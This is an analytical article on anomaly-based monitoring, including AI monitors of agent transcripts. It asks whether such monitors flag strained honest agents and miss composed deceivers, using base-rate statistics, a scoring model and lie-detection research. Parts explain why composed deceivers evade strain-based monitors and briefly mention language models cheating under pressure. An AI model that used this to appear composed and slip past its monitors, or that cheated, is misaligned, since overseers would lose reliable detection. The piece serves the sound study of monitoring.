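# Do anomaly-based monitors flag anxious honest agents and miss composed deceivers?

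## What an anomaly-based monitor does, and three ways it can fail

An anomaly-based monitor is a person or program that flags behaviour because it is unusual or looks suspicious, not because anyone has found a forbidden act. Examples include a fraud team that looks into an employee's sudden late-night logins and a border officer who pulls a sweating traveller out of the queue. AI companies now also use language models to read the transcripts (written records) of other AI agents' work and mark whatever looks wrong. These monitors rely on red flags, meaning observable behaviours such as urgency, inconsistency or a burst of activity that they treat as signs of bad intent.

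Honest agents also show warning signs. Someone who fears being disbelieved may stammer, and an AI agent that has failed the same test nine times may start trying unusual fixes in quick succession. A practised liar may do neither, which leads to the suspicion that these monitors flag anxious honest agents and miss composed deceivers. That suspicion combines three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Telling them apart requires a few statistical terms and a small model.

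### From observation to review

An anomaly-based monitor observes behaviour, scores it against a norm, and flags whatever passes a threshold for someone to review. Computer security has the clearest account of the early steps. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described anomaly detection as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect and worth investigating. Early systems learned automatically what was normal for each user. The alternative is signature detection, in which someone specifies beforehand what bad behaviour looks like and the program searches for it. This catches known attacks well but new ones badly. Anomaly detection may be able to catch new attacks, as well as insiders who misuse their legitimate access to an organisation's systems, perhaps without breaking any written rule.

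The norm can be a belief about how people behave before they do harm, rather than a pattern found in data. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. Infosecurity Magazine reported that one purpose of the guide is to teach employees which behaviours may signal a risk. Colleagues who watch each other with such a list in mind are also an anomaly-based monitor, even though nobody has computed a score. The guide does not cover the risk from AI agents working inside an organisation.

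A large volume of flags is hard for people to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published about its own AI agents. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, which is one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or about one in two thousand, after software has filtered and summarised the rest.

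Searching for a definite trace also produces many flags for few real incidents. After several security incidents in which its models had internet access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar ones. The first stage searched for public IP addresses and web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those, and the scan found the four incidents the company already knew about. The first stage did not look for strain or deceit, so the millions of flags for four incidents came from searching widely for something rare.

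### Four groups, and the measures

Two things about an agent matter here: whether it deceives and whether it shows strain. Crossing them gives four groups.

| | Shows no strain | Shows strain |
|---|---|---|
| **No deceptive aim** | Calm honest agent | Strained honest agent |
| **Deceives** | Composed deceiver | Strained deceiver |

A strained honest agent is a person or AI agent with no deceptive aim whose behaviour shows the effects of pressure, fear or repeated failure. A composed deceiver deceives without showing any of the usual signs of strain. "Strain" here means observable signs, because an AI agent's transcript can look frantic whether or not the system feels anything.

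The hit rate is the share of deceivers that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest agents that it flags. A tester who already knows which agents are deceiving can measure both, and neither depends on how common deceivers are. The base rate is the share of deceivers in the whole population under watch. Precision is the share of flagged agents that are in fact deceivers, and Bayes' theorem ties it to the other three:

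precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged agent is a deceiver equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-positive rate. If the two rates are equal, precision equals the base rate. Precision is above the base rate if the hit rate exceeds the false-positive rate, and below it if the hit rate is smaller.

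Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers judge the scores themselves by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor scores a random deceiver above a random honest agent. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score honest agents higher than deceivers. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. When both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, each figure can be calculated from the other. A d of 0.5 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, and a d of 1 to about 0.76.

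Neither figure is enough to tell how well a monitor works in practice, because a monitor acts only on the highest scores. If d is 1, which most psychologists would consider large, a monitor with its threshold set to flag 1% of honest agents catches about 9% of deceivers. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which is not about deception, compared programs that look for factual errors in scientific peer reviewers' comments, 4.8% of which contained one. Among the 5% of comments it ranked most suspicious, the PremiseCheck method found errors two to three times as often as random picking would. A simpler method had a similar AUROC but did little better than random among its own top 5%.

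### Three claims in one question

The mildest claim is weak discrimination, meaning that red flags separate deceivers from honest agents only a little. The AUROC would then be not far above 0.5, and the hit rate not far above the false-positive rate. It is natural to expect this with insiders, because everyone being monitored has permission to be there and most of what a thief does resembles work. Mika Aalto, who heads the security firm Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles".

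Even a very good monitor can have low precision, meaning that most of its flags fall on honest agents, because deceivers are rare. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would fall only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to one in a thousand, precision would fall to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate here because almost all the records are innocent.

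The outcome then depends on how people respond to the alarms. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are a small share of users, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

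Axelsson acknowledged a complication for anomaly detectors in particular. Some of them are meant to detect whether the person using an account is still its owner, rather than to spot a single intrusion, and a stolen identity may affect far more than ten records. The base rate therefore depends on what one counts. An insider who copies files for a month is one person among thousands but may account for hundreds of unusual sessions, which gives the monitor many more chances to detect the insider than a count of people suggests.

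Inversion is the strongest claim and the one the original suspicion depends on. It means that honest agents score as more suspicious than deceivers, so the monitor does worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. To establish inversion, an organisation has to compare the scores of known deceivers with those of known honest agents. Counting false alarms is not enough, however many there are. Known deceivers are hard to find outside a laboratory.

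### A model of the suspicion score

Suppose that a monitor gives each agent a suspicion score S:

S = aP + bD + noise

P is 1 if the agent is under strain and D is 1 if it deceives; otherwise each is 0. Strain adds a points to the score, deceit adds b points on top of any from strain, and the noise is ordinary variation that averages zero in every group. Calm honest agents then average 0, composed deceivers b, strained honest agents a, and strained deceivers a + b.

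A strained honest agent therefore scores higher on average than a composed deceiver whenever a exceeds b, meaning that the monitor reacts more to strain than to deceit itself. People who complain about such monitors usually have this comparison in mind. However, it covers only two of the four groups, so it does not by itself show that the monitor as a whole does worse than chance.

For that, let h be the share of honest agents who are under strain and k the share of deceivers who are. Honest agents average ah. Deceivers average ak + b. The honest average is the higher one when ah > ak + b, and dividing by a gives the condition (for positive a):

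h − k > b/a

Honest agents score higher than deceivers on average when the share of honest agents under strain exceeds the share of deceivers under strain by more than b/a. Two shares can differ by at most 1, so this requires a to be greater than b, but that alone is not enough. If strain adds twice as much to the score as deceit does, b/a is one half, and the strained share must be more than 50 percentage points higher among honest agents, for example 60% against 5%. If deceivers are strained at least as often as honest agents, honest agents cannot score higher on average for any positive b. If deceit adds nothing to the score, b is zero, and any excess of strain among honest agents is enough.

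The condition is exact for averages but only approximate for the AUROC, which measures how often a deceiver outranks an honest agent, not by how much. Suppose a is 10, b is 1, and 30% of honest agents and 10% of deceivers are under strain. The honest average is then 3 and the deceivers' average is 2. Yet if there is hardly any noise, a deceiver still outranks an honest agent 73% of the time, because a minority of very high scores pulls up the honest average while most honest agents stay at zero. When the noise is large compared with a and b, the two measures agree. A study that reports only averages can mislead in either direction about how a monitor would rank agents.

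In this model, the observed gap between deceivers and honest agents is b − a(h − k), so a study isolates b only if it compares the two groups at equal strain. An experiment with frightened liars and relaxed truth-tellers measures a + b, and fright may account for the whole result. If the truth-tellers are frightened and the liars relaxed, the same monitor measures b − a, which can be negative.

### Ten thousand agents

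An invented example shows how low precision differs from inversion. A monitor watches 10,000 agents. It flags 1% of the 8,990 that are calm and honest, and 20% of the 1,000 that are honest but under strain. The remaining 10 are deceivers. The table gives the expected number of flags if the monitor flags 1% of deceivers, the same rate as for calm honest agents, and if it flags 80% of them.

| | Agents | Flags, deceivers at 1% | Flags, deceivers at 80% |
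|---|---|---|---|
| Calm honest | 8,990 | 90 | 90 |
| Strained honest | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Deceivers | 10 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 298 |
| Precision | | 0.03% | 2.7% |

If the monitor flags 1% of deceivers, about 69% of its flags fall on strained honest agents, who make up a tenth of the population. On average, it catches one deceiver for every ten populations of 10,000 agents. This is inversion at the threshold, because the monitor flags 2.9% of all honest agents, nearly three times the rate for deceivers. Its precision is about a third of the 0.1% base rate, so choosing the same number of agents (290) at random would catch more deceivers on average.

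If the monitor flags 80% of deceivers, it catches eight of the ten. The flags look much the same as before. There are 298 instead of 290, two thirds still fall on strained honest agents, and precision is still under 3%. But a flagged agent is now about 27 times as likely to be a deceiver as an agent picked at random, so low precision does not prove inversion. For a flagged agent to be more likely guilty than innocent at this base rate, a monitor with this hit rate would need a false-positive rate below 0.08%.

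The scoring model reproduces both columns, assuming that all ten deceivers are composed and the noise is normally distributed. For 1% of calm and 20% of strained honest agents to exceed the threshold, strain must raise the score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. A 1% hit rate then means that deceit adds nothing to the score, which gives an AUROC of about 0.46. An 80% hit rate means that deceit adds about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98. The 0.46 is close to chance because nine in ten honest agents are calm and indistinguishable from the deceivers. Honest agents therefore tend to outrank deceivers only slightly over the whole ranking, but the tendency is strong among the top scores, which are the ones the monitor acts on.

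Operators usually respond to too many false alarms by raising the threshold, but that makes this worse. If the operator of the inverted monitor raises it from 2.3 to 3 standard deviations, the number of flags drops from 290 to about 77. But the share of flags that fall on strained honest agents rises from 69% to about 84%, and the chance of flagging any given deceiver drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

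Review can make up for low precision. Careful reviewers who worked through the 298 flags would find the eight deceivers, but 290 honest agents would be under suspicion for a while. Review can't fix the inverted monitor, because the deceivers are not among the agents it flags. The results are worse if reviewers rely on the same red flags as the monitor, because they will then clear the calm honest agents and keep the strained ones under suspicion.

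### Reasons to expect inversion, and reasons to doubt it

The best argument for inversion is that a deceiver knows it has something to hide, so it can prepare a story and manage its appearance. This lowers both k, the share of deceivers who show strain, and b, whatever else gives deceit away. An honest agent has no reason to do either and may not know that its behaviour looks odd. Accusing it can also produce the signs that seem to confirm the accusation. Selection may strengthen the inversion over time, because a monitor that removes the deceivers who show strain leaves the composed ones.

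One reply is that even a calm deceiver has to do things that an honest agent does not, such as opening files it has no use for or keeping a false account consistent with a true record. These extra acts leave traces, which makes b large in the model. Experiments with employees told to steal documents tested for traces of this kind.

The other reply is that strain and deceit are not independent. Experiments on language models that cheat suggest that pressure can cause misconduct, and people in debt or facing dismissal may have more reason to steal than their colleagues. If so, k may be higher than h, and strain would be a useful warning even where deceit itself produces no detectable sign. But acting on that warning without more evidence would be unfair, because most agents under pressure still do nothing wrong.

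We can't determine from principle alone which of these effects is larger, and the answer may differ between red flags. Visible nervousness probably has a large a and a small b. The web addresses in Anthropic's scan are close to the opposite, since an agent's strain has little to do with whether its transcript contains them. A burst of activity is harder to classify, because an employee could produce one by copying files to take to a competitor or by working to meet a deadline.

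## Nervousness as a sign of lying: the laboratory record

Most people expect liars to look nervous. In surveys, they mention averted eyes, fidgeting, shifts of posture, a higher voice and stumbling speech. Averted eyes were the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries one research team surveyed. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, take these answers to mean that people expect lying to cause nervousness and nervousness to show. Psychologists have tested that expectation for decades by having some people lie and others tell the truth, and comparing their behavior.

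### Liars and truth-tellers compared

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign college students to lie or tell the truth, for example about their opinions or something they have just seen. Coders then score the recordings for behaviours, which psychologists call cues, such as how often a speaker blinks or how high the voice is. The researchers compare the liars' scores with the truth-tellers' to calculate an effect size d for each cue.

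*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 of these estimates, covering 158 cues. Liars were less forthcoming in some ways, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense, but many cues had little or no connection with lying. The median d was only 0.10. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reports that, of the 26 cues in that analysis with at least ten studies behind them, eight differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers and 18 did not. The table shows some of each, and its last two columns convert d into other measures, again assuming normal curves of equal width.

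| Cue in liars | Studies | d | AUROC | Hit rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer details | 24 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 8.9% |
| Uncertain words and voice | 10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 8.9% |
| Nervous, tense appearance | 16 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 8.5% |
| Higher voice | 21 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 7.6% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 6.9% |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.1% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 5.0% |

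A nervous and tense appearance is therefore one of the stronger cues among those studied often. But it is an overall impression, and several of the specific behaviours that people associate with nerves were weaker cues. Liars did not blink or shift posture much more than truth-tellers, and they did not pause more often. For this reason Hartwig and Bond reject the simple rule that liars are more nervous, although they accept that liars may be somewhat more tense, since their pupils are wider and their voices higher.

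Nervous appearance distinguishes liars from truth-tellers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58). A monitor set to flag the most nervous 5% of truth-tellers would also flag about 8.5% of liars, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 1.7. In a population of 10,000 with ten deceivers, it would flag about 500 honest people and, on average, slightly less than one deceiver.

Nervousness discriminates weakly and with very low precision, but the average liar in these experiments did look a little more nervous than the average truth-teller (an effect of 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.38). However, the experimenters compared all the liars with all the truth-tellers, without separating anxious speakers from calm ones. Most participants had nothing to lose, so both groups were probably mostly calm. If having to lie made some of the liars anxious, the 0.27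 already includes that anxiety.

Experts disagree about nervousness. In a survey by University of Gothenburg researchers, reported in BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, 82% of experts agreed that liars are no more likely than truth-tellers to look away, and 70% agreed that liars do not seem more nervous. The opinion about looking away fits the evidence well. The opinion about nervousness is harder to justify, because the estimate for nervousness is almost as large as the one for lack of detail, which about 70% of the same experts accepted as a real cue.

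### Why judges do little better than chance

People watching someone speak can combine many cues, which might make their judgments more accurate than any single cue would. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

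As a monitor, the average judge has a hit rate of 47% and a false-positive rate of 39%, so a judgment that someone is lying multiplies the odds of a lie by only 1.2. If one statement in a hundred were a lie, about 1.2% of the statements that judges called lies would be lies. Bond and DePaulo also give an accuracy d of about 0.40, but this compares the judges' average margin over chance with the spread among judges, not how liars appeared with how truth-tellers appeared. The hit rate and false-positive rate imply that liars and truth-tellers appeared about 0.2 standard deviations apart.

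Judges also detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker. Hartwig and Bond note that people who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong cues, or because liars give them too little evidence. Teaching people the right cues would help in the first case but make little difference in the second. Hartwig and Bond set out to separate the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they can't observe directly.

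The model gives each cue a validity, which is its correlation with actual lying, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with judgments that someone is lying. Truthful statements tend to contain more details, and the correlation between details and lying is −0.20. Judges also treat details as a sign of honesty, and the correlation between details and being judged a liar is −0.37. They use this cue in the right direction but, if anything, rely on it too heavily.

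With many cues, the usual form of the model splits accuracy into three factors, apart from a further term for anything that the measured cues miss:

accuracy ≈ R₁ × R₂ × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar. R₁ is how well all the cues together predict lying, R₂ is how well they predict the judge's verdict, and G is how closely those two predictions agree. G would be low if judges used the wrong cues, and R₁ would be low if the cues were weak. If R₁ is 0.3, R₂ is 0.8 and G is 0.9, accuracy is about 0.22. Raising G to 1 would increase accuracy only to 0.24, whereas doubling R₁ would increase it to 0.43.

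Hartwig and Bond found very strong agreement between the two sets of predictions. In a separate analysis of 66 cues, judges mostly suspected speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact, which people often mention in surveys, had a correlation of only −0.15 with suspicion. People's explicit theories of lying are thus worse than their actual judgments. Hartwig and Bond conclude that judges rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the cues are weak.

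Better training in cues, or a program that weighed the same cues more carefully, is therefore unlikely to help much. However, the analysis treats cues separately, and Levine points out that they occur together and that people respond to someone's whole demeanour. This matters for honest people, because a speaker can seem incompetent or ambivalent for many reasons other than lying.

### Effects that shrink as evidence accumulates

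Even these weak cues may be weaker than published studies suggest. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used Monte Carlo simulations, which generate many artificial sets of studies, and found that publication bias, small samples and small numbers of estimates per cue may have greatly inflated many of the effects.

When researchers compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, the observed d must be at least 0.64 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true d for a cue were 0.10 and journals printed only significant results, every printed effect would be more than six times as large as the true one, and some would point in the wrong direction. Researchers would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.27.

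Levine compared successive meta-analyses of cues to lying and found that the effect size for vocal pitch fell from 2.26 in 1981 to 0.21 in 2003 and then to 0.18. The effect size for wider pupils fell from 1.49 to 0.39. For hand movements, the 2003 analysis found no difference between liars and truth-tellers in 29 studies with 951 people. A later analysis reported a d of 0.38, but it included only five studies with 308 people.

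Luke argues that the published effects are too large and, based on the simulations, that researchers can't even tell whether any given cue in this literature is real or a false positive. If the true effect for nervousness were half the published one, the AUROC would be about 0.54, and a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would catch fewer than 7% of liars. The confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.38 is also less reassuring, because it was calculated by taking the published estimates at face value. These problems don't show that truth-tellers look more nervous than liars, but they make the small advantage that nervousness seemed to offer much less certain.

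### The fear of being disbelieved

Most people in these experiments did not care much whether anyone believed them, but an employee under investigation for theft does, guilty or innocent. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, whether they are lying or telling the truth.

An older hypothesis about liars, the motivation impairment effect, is a plausible explanation. As *Testing the motivation impairment effect during deceptive and truthful interaction* describes it, people who try hard to deceive become more aroused and control their behaviour more, and observers notice. The hypothesis predicts this only when observers have access to nonverbal behaviour. When they have only the words, trying harder should help the liar. Arousal and self-control are not unique to liars, so an honest person who badly wants to be believed could look suspicious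 for the same reasons.

The psychologist Paul Ekman uses the term "Othello error" for mistaking a truthful person's fear for a sign of lying. In Shakespeare's play, Othello sees that Desdemona is afraid and concludes that she has betrayed him, but she is innocent and afraid because he doesn't believe her. Ekman writes in the Paul Ekman Group's *Errors in detecting lies* that "emotions do not tell you their cause". An innocent person's fear of being disbelieved looks the same as a guilty person's fear of being caught.

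Ekman describes a related mistake, the Brokaw hazard, which is to ignore how individuals differ. A liar may show no sign of deceit while a truthful person does, and some people look dishonest whatever they say. Ekman also warns that the absence of telltale expressions does not prove someone truthful, since not all liars show them. His warnings cover both the strained honest agent and the composed deceiver, although he believes that behaviour can betray lies.

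Raising the penalties doesn't remove the problem. Ekman writes, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Othello error*, that the severity of the punishment affects a truthful person's fear of being misjudged as much as a liar's fear of being caught, because both would suffer the same consequences.

Whether this leads to inversion depends on who is under pressure. Suppose pressure makes anyone look one standard deviation more nervous and lying adds the laboratory's 0.27. If honest people and liars are under equal pressure, liars still look slightly more nervous. But an honest person under pressure looks 0.73 standard deviations more nervous than a liar under none, and the AUROC for comparing only those two groups would be about 0.30. For honest people to look more nervous than liars on average, the share under pressure would have to be more than 27 percentage points higher among the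 honest. The one standard deviation is a guess, because the laboratory record provides a rough value for the effect of lying but no comparable figure for the effect of being under suspicion.

### The case for higher stakes and combined cues

Researchers who defend behavioural cues accept much of this but think the experiments tested the cues unfairly. In *Why Don't We Catch Liars?*, Ekman argues that only high-stakes lies are likely to arouse the fear, guilt or excitement that gives liars away. A student who pretends to hold an opinion for course credit has little reason to feel these emotions.

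DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues to deception when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money, and when the lies concerned transgressions. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) quote the figures in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*. Among highly motivated speakers, the effect size (d) was 0.35 for looking nervous and 0.59 for vocal pitch. Among speakers with little motivation, neither differed significantly from zero.

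These figures count against inversion, at least when liars and truth-tellers have equally strong reasons to be believed. They are also compatible with Bond and DePaulo's finding, since motivation can make everyone look more deceptive and still affect liars more. But the improvement is modest. With a d of 0.59 and a 5% false-positive rate, a monitor would still miss about 85% of liars, and Luke's doubts also apply here. The difference for transgressions may also come partly from guilt about the act rather than from the lie, because people who lie about a transgression have usually done something wrong and the truth-tellers have not. That might not matter to an investigator who is looking for wrongdoers.

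Levine objects that the argument about stakes tends to become circular. If the expected cues fail to appear, its supporters conclude that the stakes were too low, and their only evidence for low stakes is the missing cues. This is a fair objection to explaining away a failed experiment, but it has less force against a comparison of high and low motivation in which researchers classify the studies by something other than their results.

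Matsumoto and Wilson, who both work with Humintell, a company that sells training in reading behaviour, also object that DePaulo and colleagues analysed each cue separately. Fear might show in one person's face and another's voice, so a combination of cues could detect lies even if each cue is weak on its own. They cite an early study that correctly classified 85% of statements using several channels, and a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond in which combinations of cues detected lies with nearly 68% accuracy. If the errors fell equally on liars and truth-tellers, 68% would correspond to a d of about 0.94 and an AUROC of about 0.75. At a 5% false-positive rate, the hit rate would be about 24%, nearly three times the rate for nervousness alone.

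In principle, twelve independent cues with a d of 0.27 each would reach a combined d of 0.94, because the combined effect grows with the square root of the number of cues. But cues of nervousness are not independent. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, twelve of them would reach only about 0.45, and adding more cues of the same kind would never take the total past 0.5. A strong combination therefore needs cues of different kinds, such as lack of detail alongside a tense voice.

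Some of the reported accuracy is probably also an artefact. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge that adding predictors always improves the fit to the data at hand and that the results may not carry over to new people, especially when samples are small. Hartwig and Bond concluded from the 2014 meta-analysis that the setting, including the stakes, made no difference to how well behaviour separated liars from truth-tellers. Matsumoto and Wilson respond that this analysis, unlike the 2003 one, examined combined cues. Stakes could therefore still matter to single cues, but the 2014 result gives no reason to expect a combination of cues to work better when the stakes are real.

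Combining cues also does little to help an honest person under strain if all the cues respond to strain. Adding up a tense voice, fidgeting and a worried face gives a more precise measure of how nervous someone is. In the scoring model, combining such cues increases the effects of strain and deceit in the same proportion, so the condition for inversion does not change. If honest people are the more nervous group, the combined score will rank them as more suspicious than liars more reliably than any single cue.

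The dispute also covers facial expressions. Matsumoto and Wilson point out that the 2003 analysis contained little on them and mostly counted movements like raised brows, which don't correspond to a particular emotion. They cite later experiments with meaningful stakes in which facial expressions of emotion distinguished liars from truth-tellers. The evidence is weaker for microexpressions, the very brief expressions that supposedly reveal hidden feelings. These made up only 2% of all expressions in the first study to look for them, and by Matsumoto and Wilson's own account the early results were equivocal.

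The two sides are closer on honest people's nerves than the dispute suggests. Matsumoto and Wilson quote a 2023 review by Patterson and colleagues, who warn that people may be stressed because they fear an accusation, resent the suspicion or dislike being put on the spot. Matsumoto and Wilson agree, and report that both truth-tellers and liars felt stronger emotions in their own mock-crime experiments. The two groups' emotions rose equally in one experiment but not in another. Matsumoto and Wilson argue that where both groups are equally stressed, stress can't explain any difference in their behaviour. This is correct, and a good reason to design experiments that way, but nobody equalises stress among the people a monitor watches at work.

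They also recommend comparing a person's answers to some questions with their answers to others. This accounts for people who always look nervous, but it doesn't fully deal with the Othello error, because an innocent suspect may be relaxed when talking about a childhood home and frightened when asked about the missing money.

A more direct test is to frighten some of the truth-tellers for reasons unrelated to lying. DeTurck and Miller did something close to this in 1985, in an experiment that Levine considers unusually realistic and rigorous. They found six behaviours, including hand gestures, pauses and slow responses, that distinguished liars even from truth-tellers who were aroused for other reasons. The effects ranged from 0.72 to 1.18, large enough for a useful monitor. In the 2003 meta-analysis, however, d was 0.00 for hand movements, 0.01 for silent pauses and 0.02 for response delay.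 The meta-analysis compared liars with truth-tellers in general, so it gives strong grounds for doubting the 1985 effects but doesn't settle how liars differ from frightened truth-tellers.

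## People who look honest and people who look dishonest

Averages over many speakers, like the small effect for nervousness, hide large differences between individuals. Some people seem sincere to almost everyone, and others arouse suspicion even when they tell the truth. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this quality sender demeanor, where the "sender" is the person whose honesty is being judged. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine argues that demeanor has little to do with actual honesty. It consists of 11 behaviours and impressions that work together, and according to Levine's *Research Highlights (older stuff)*, it affects audiences in much the same way, even across cultures.

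If looking dishonest is as common among honest people as among liars, some honest people will look like liars and some liars will look honest. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, describes these two groups as awkward, socially unskilled honest people and smooth liars. They closely resemble strained honest agents and composed deceivers, although an awkward person may be awkward all the time, even without pressure.

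Differences between speakers matter more because judges hardly differ in skill. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. The internal consistency of judges' accuracy was only 0.13, where 1 would mean that judges who did well on some statements always did well on others. A judge with a high score was probably lucky or had speakers who were easy to judge.

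*Deceptively simple* uses measures from signal detection theory to separate two ways speakers can differ. Credibility is how often people believe a speaker's statements, whether or not they are true. Discriminability is how well people can tell a speaker's lies from the same speaker's truths. Differences in demeanor are differences in credibility, so a speaker everyone believes isn't necessarily harder to read than one everyone doubts. People will be right about the first speaker's truths and the second speaker's lies.

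### Matched and mismatched speakers

In *Sender Demeanor* (2011), Levine and seven colleagues tested how much demeanor matters. They selected speakers by how believable they seemed and whether they were telling the truth, and sorted them into sets where demeanor matched honesty and sets where it didn't.

| | Looks honest | Looks dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| **Tells the truth** | Matched | Mismatched |
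| **Lies** | Mismatched | Matched |

Judges did well on matched speakers and badly on mismatched ones, and whether a set of speakers was matched or mismatched explained up to 98% of the variance in their accuracy. A popular account by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, as summarised in LitCharts' *Chapter Seven*, gives a rough idea of the gap, with one group of speakers whom 80% of judges got right and another whom 80% got wrong.

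It is easy to see why accuracy falls below chance. Suppose that judges believe honest-looking speakers 80% of the time and dishonest-looking ones 20% of the time, and that nothing else affects them. In a matched set, they correctly believe 80% of the truths and correctly doubt 80% of the lies. In a mismatched set, they believe only 20% of the truths and doubt only 20% of the lies, so they are right 20% of the time. More generally, let p be the rate at which they believe honest-looking speakers and q the rate for dishonest-looking ones. If each set contains equal numbers of truths and lies, then:

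accuracy on matched speakers = (p + 1 − q) / 2

accuracy on mismatched speakers = (q + 1 − p) / 2

When judges rely only on demeanor, their accuracy on matched speakers and their accuracy on mismatched speakers always add up to 100%. A general tendency to believe people makes judges believe both honest-looking and dishonest-looking speakers more often, but it doesn't change that total. These judges therefore score as far below 50% on mismatched speakers as they score above it on matched ones.

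The scoring model gives the same result if P means that a speaker looks dishonest. In a mismatched set, every honest speaker looks dishonest and no liar does. The difference h − k is then 1, its highest possible value, and honest speakers score as more suspicious whenever a exceeds b. In a matched set, h − k is −1 and liars score higher by a + b. If demeanor is unrelated to honesty in the population as a whole, h equals k and liars score higher by only b, the small advantage over chance that most experiments find.

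The 98% mostly reflects how consistently judges responded to the speakers. It doesn't tell us how common mismatched people are, because the experimenters chose the speakers. If two equally large groups of judges each watched one set, 98% would mean the groups' average accuracies differed by about 14 standard deviations. The experiments show that inversion can happen with real speakers and ordinary judges, but the experimenters measured it where h − k was as large as possible.

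Suppose that in an unselected population, a fifth of honest people and a fifth of deceivers look dishonest. Among 10,000 people with ten deceivers, a monitor that flagged everyone who looked dishonest would flag about 1,998 honest people and two deceivers, and miss the other eight. Its precision would be 0.1%, the same as the base rate, so it would do no worse than picking 2,000 people at random. The honest people it flagged could still fairly complain that it harasses awkward people and lets smooth liars through, even though it flags honest people and deceivers at the same rate.

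Demeanor can also mislead people in live conversation. Van Swol, Braun and Kolb's *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication* describes a bargaining game played in pairs. One player divided a sum of money and could lie about how much there was, because the other player didn't know. Players who thought their partner had a dishonest demeanor became more suspicious and worse at recognising the truth. Demeanor did not help players detect lies, and they detected lies better over text chat than face to face. This is evidence that seeming dishonest harms honest people, and it comes from speakers who were not hand-picked. However, the study measured demeanor by how the partner seemed to the other player, and someone who is already suspicious may also see a dishonest manner.

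### A few transparent liars

If judgments depended only on demeanor, average accuracy would be 50%, but it is 54%. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* argues that the difference comes from a small share of people who are very bad liars and usually give themselves away, and that most other people lie well enough that judges can only guess.

If about one liar in eight is transparent, judges would reach 54% accuracy even if they could not tell the other seven from honest people. Judges wrongly doubt about 39% of truthful statements. Suppose they doubt ordinary liars at the same rate and always catch transparent ones, whose share of all liars is t. The share of lies they catch is then t + 0.39(1 − t). Setting this equal to the observed 47% gives a t of about 0.13.

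A cue's small average effect could then come from a few liars who show it strongly. If 13% of liars looked two standard deviations more nervous than truth-tellers and the rest looked no different, the average effect would be 0.26, almost exactly the published figure for nervousness. A monitor set to flag 1% of honest people would then catch nearly 6% of liars, compared with about 2% if every liar looked 0.26 standard deviations more nervous. Nervousness would be more useful than its average effect suggests, but about 85% of the liars caught would come from the 13% who looked more nervous.

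Later evidence has challenged the idea that looking honest or dishonest depends on the person rather than the particular lie. Most studies use one statement per speaker, so they can't separate a bad liar from a bad lie. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) collected several statements from each speaker and more than 45,000 judgments for *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* They found that some statements were easier to judge correctly than others, but speakers did not differ in this way. Differences between statements accounted for 21% of the variance in accuracy, mostly because some were true and others false. Judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy but 46% of the variance in confidence.

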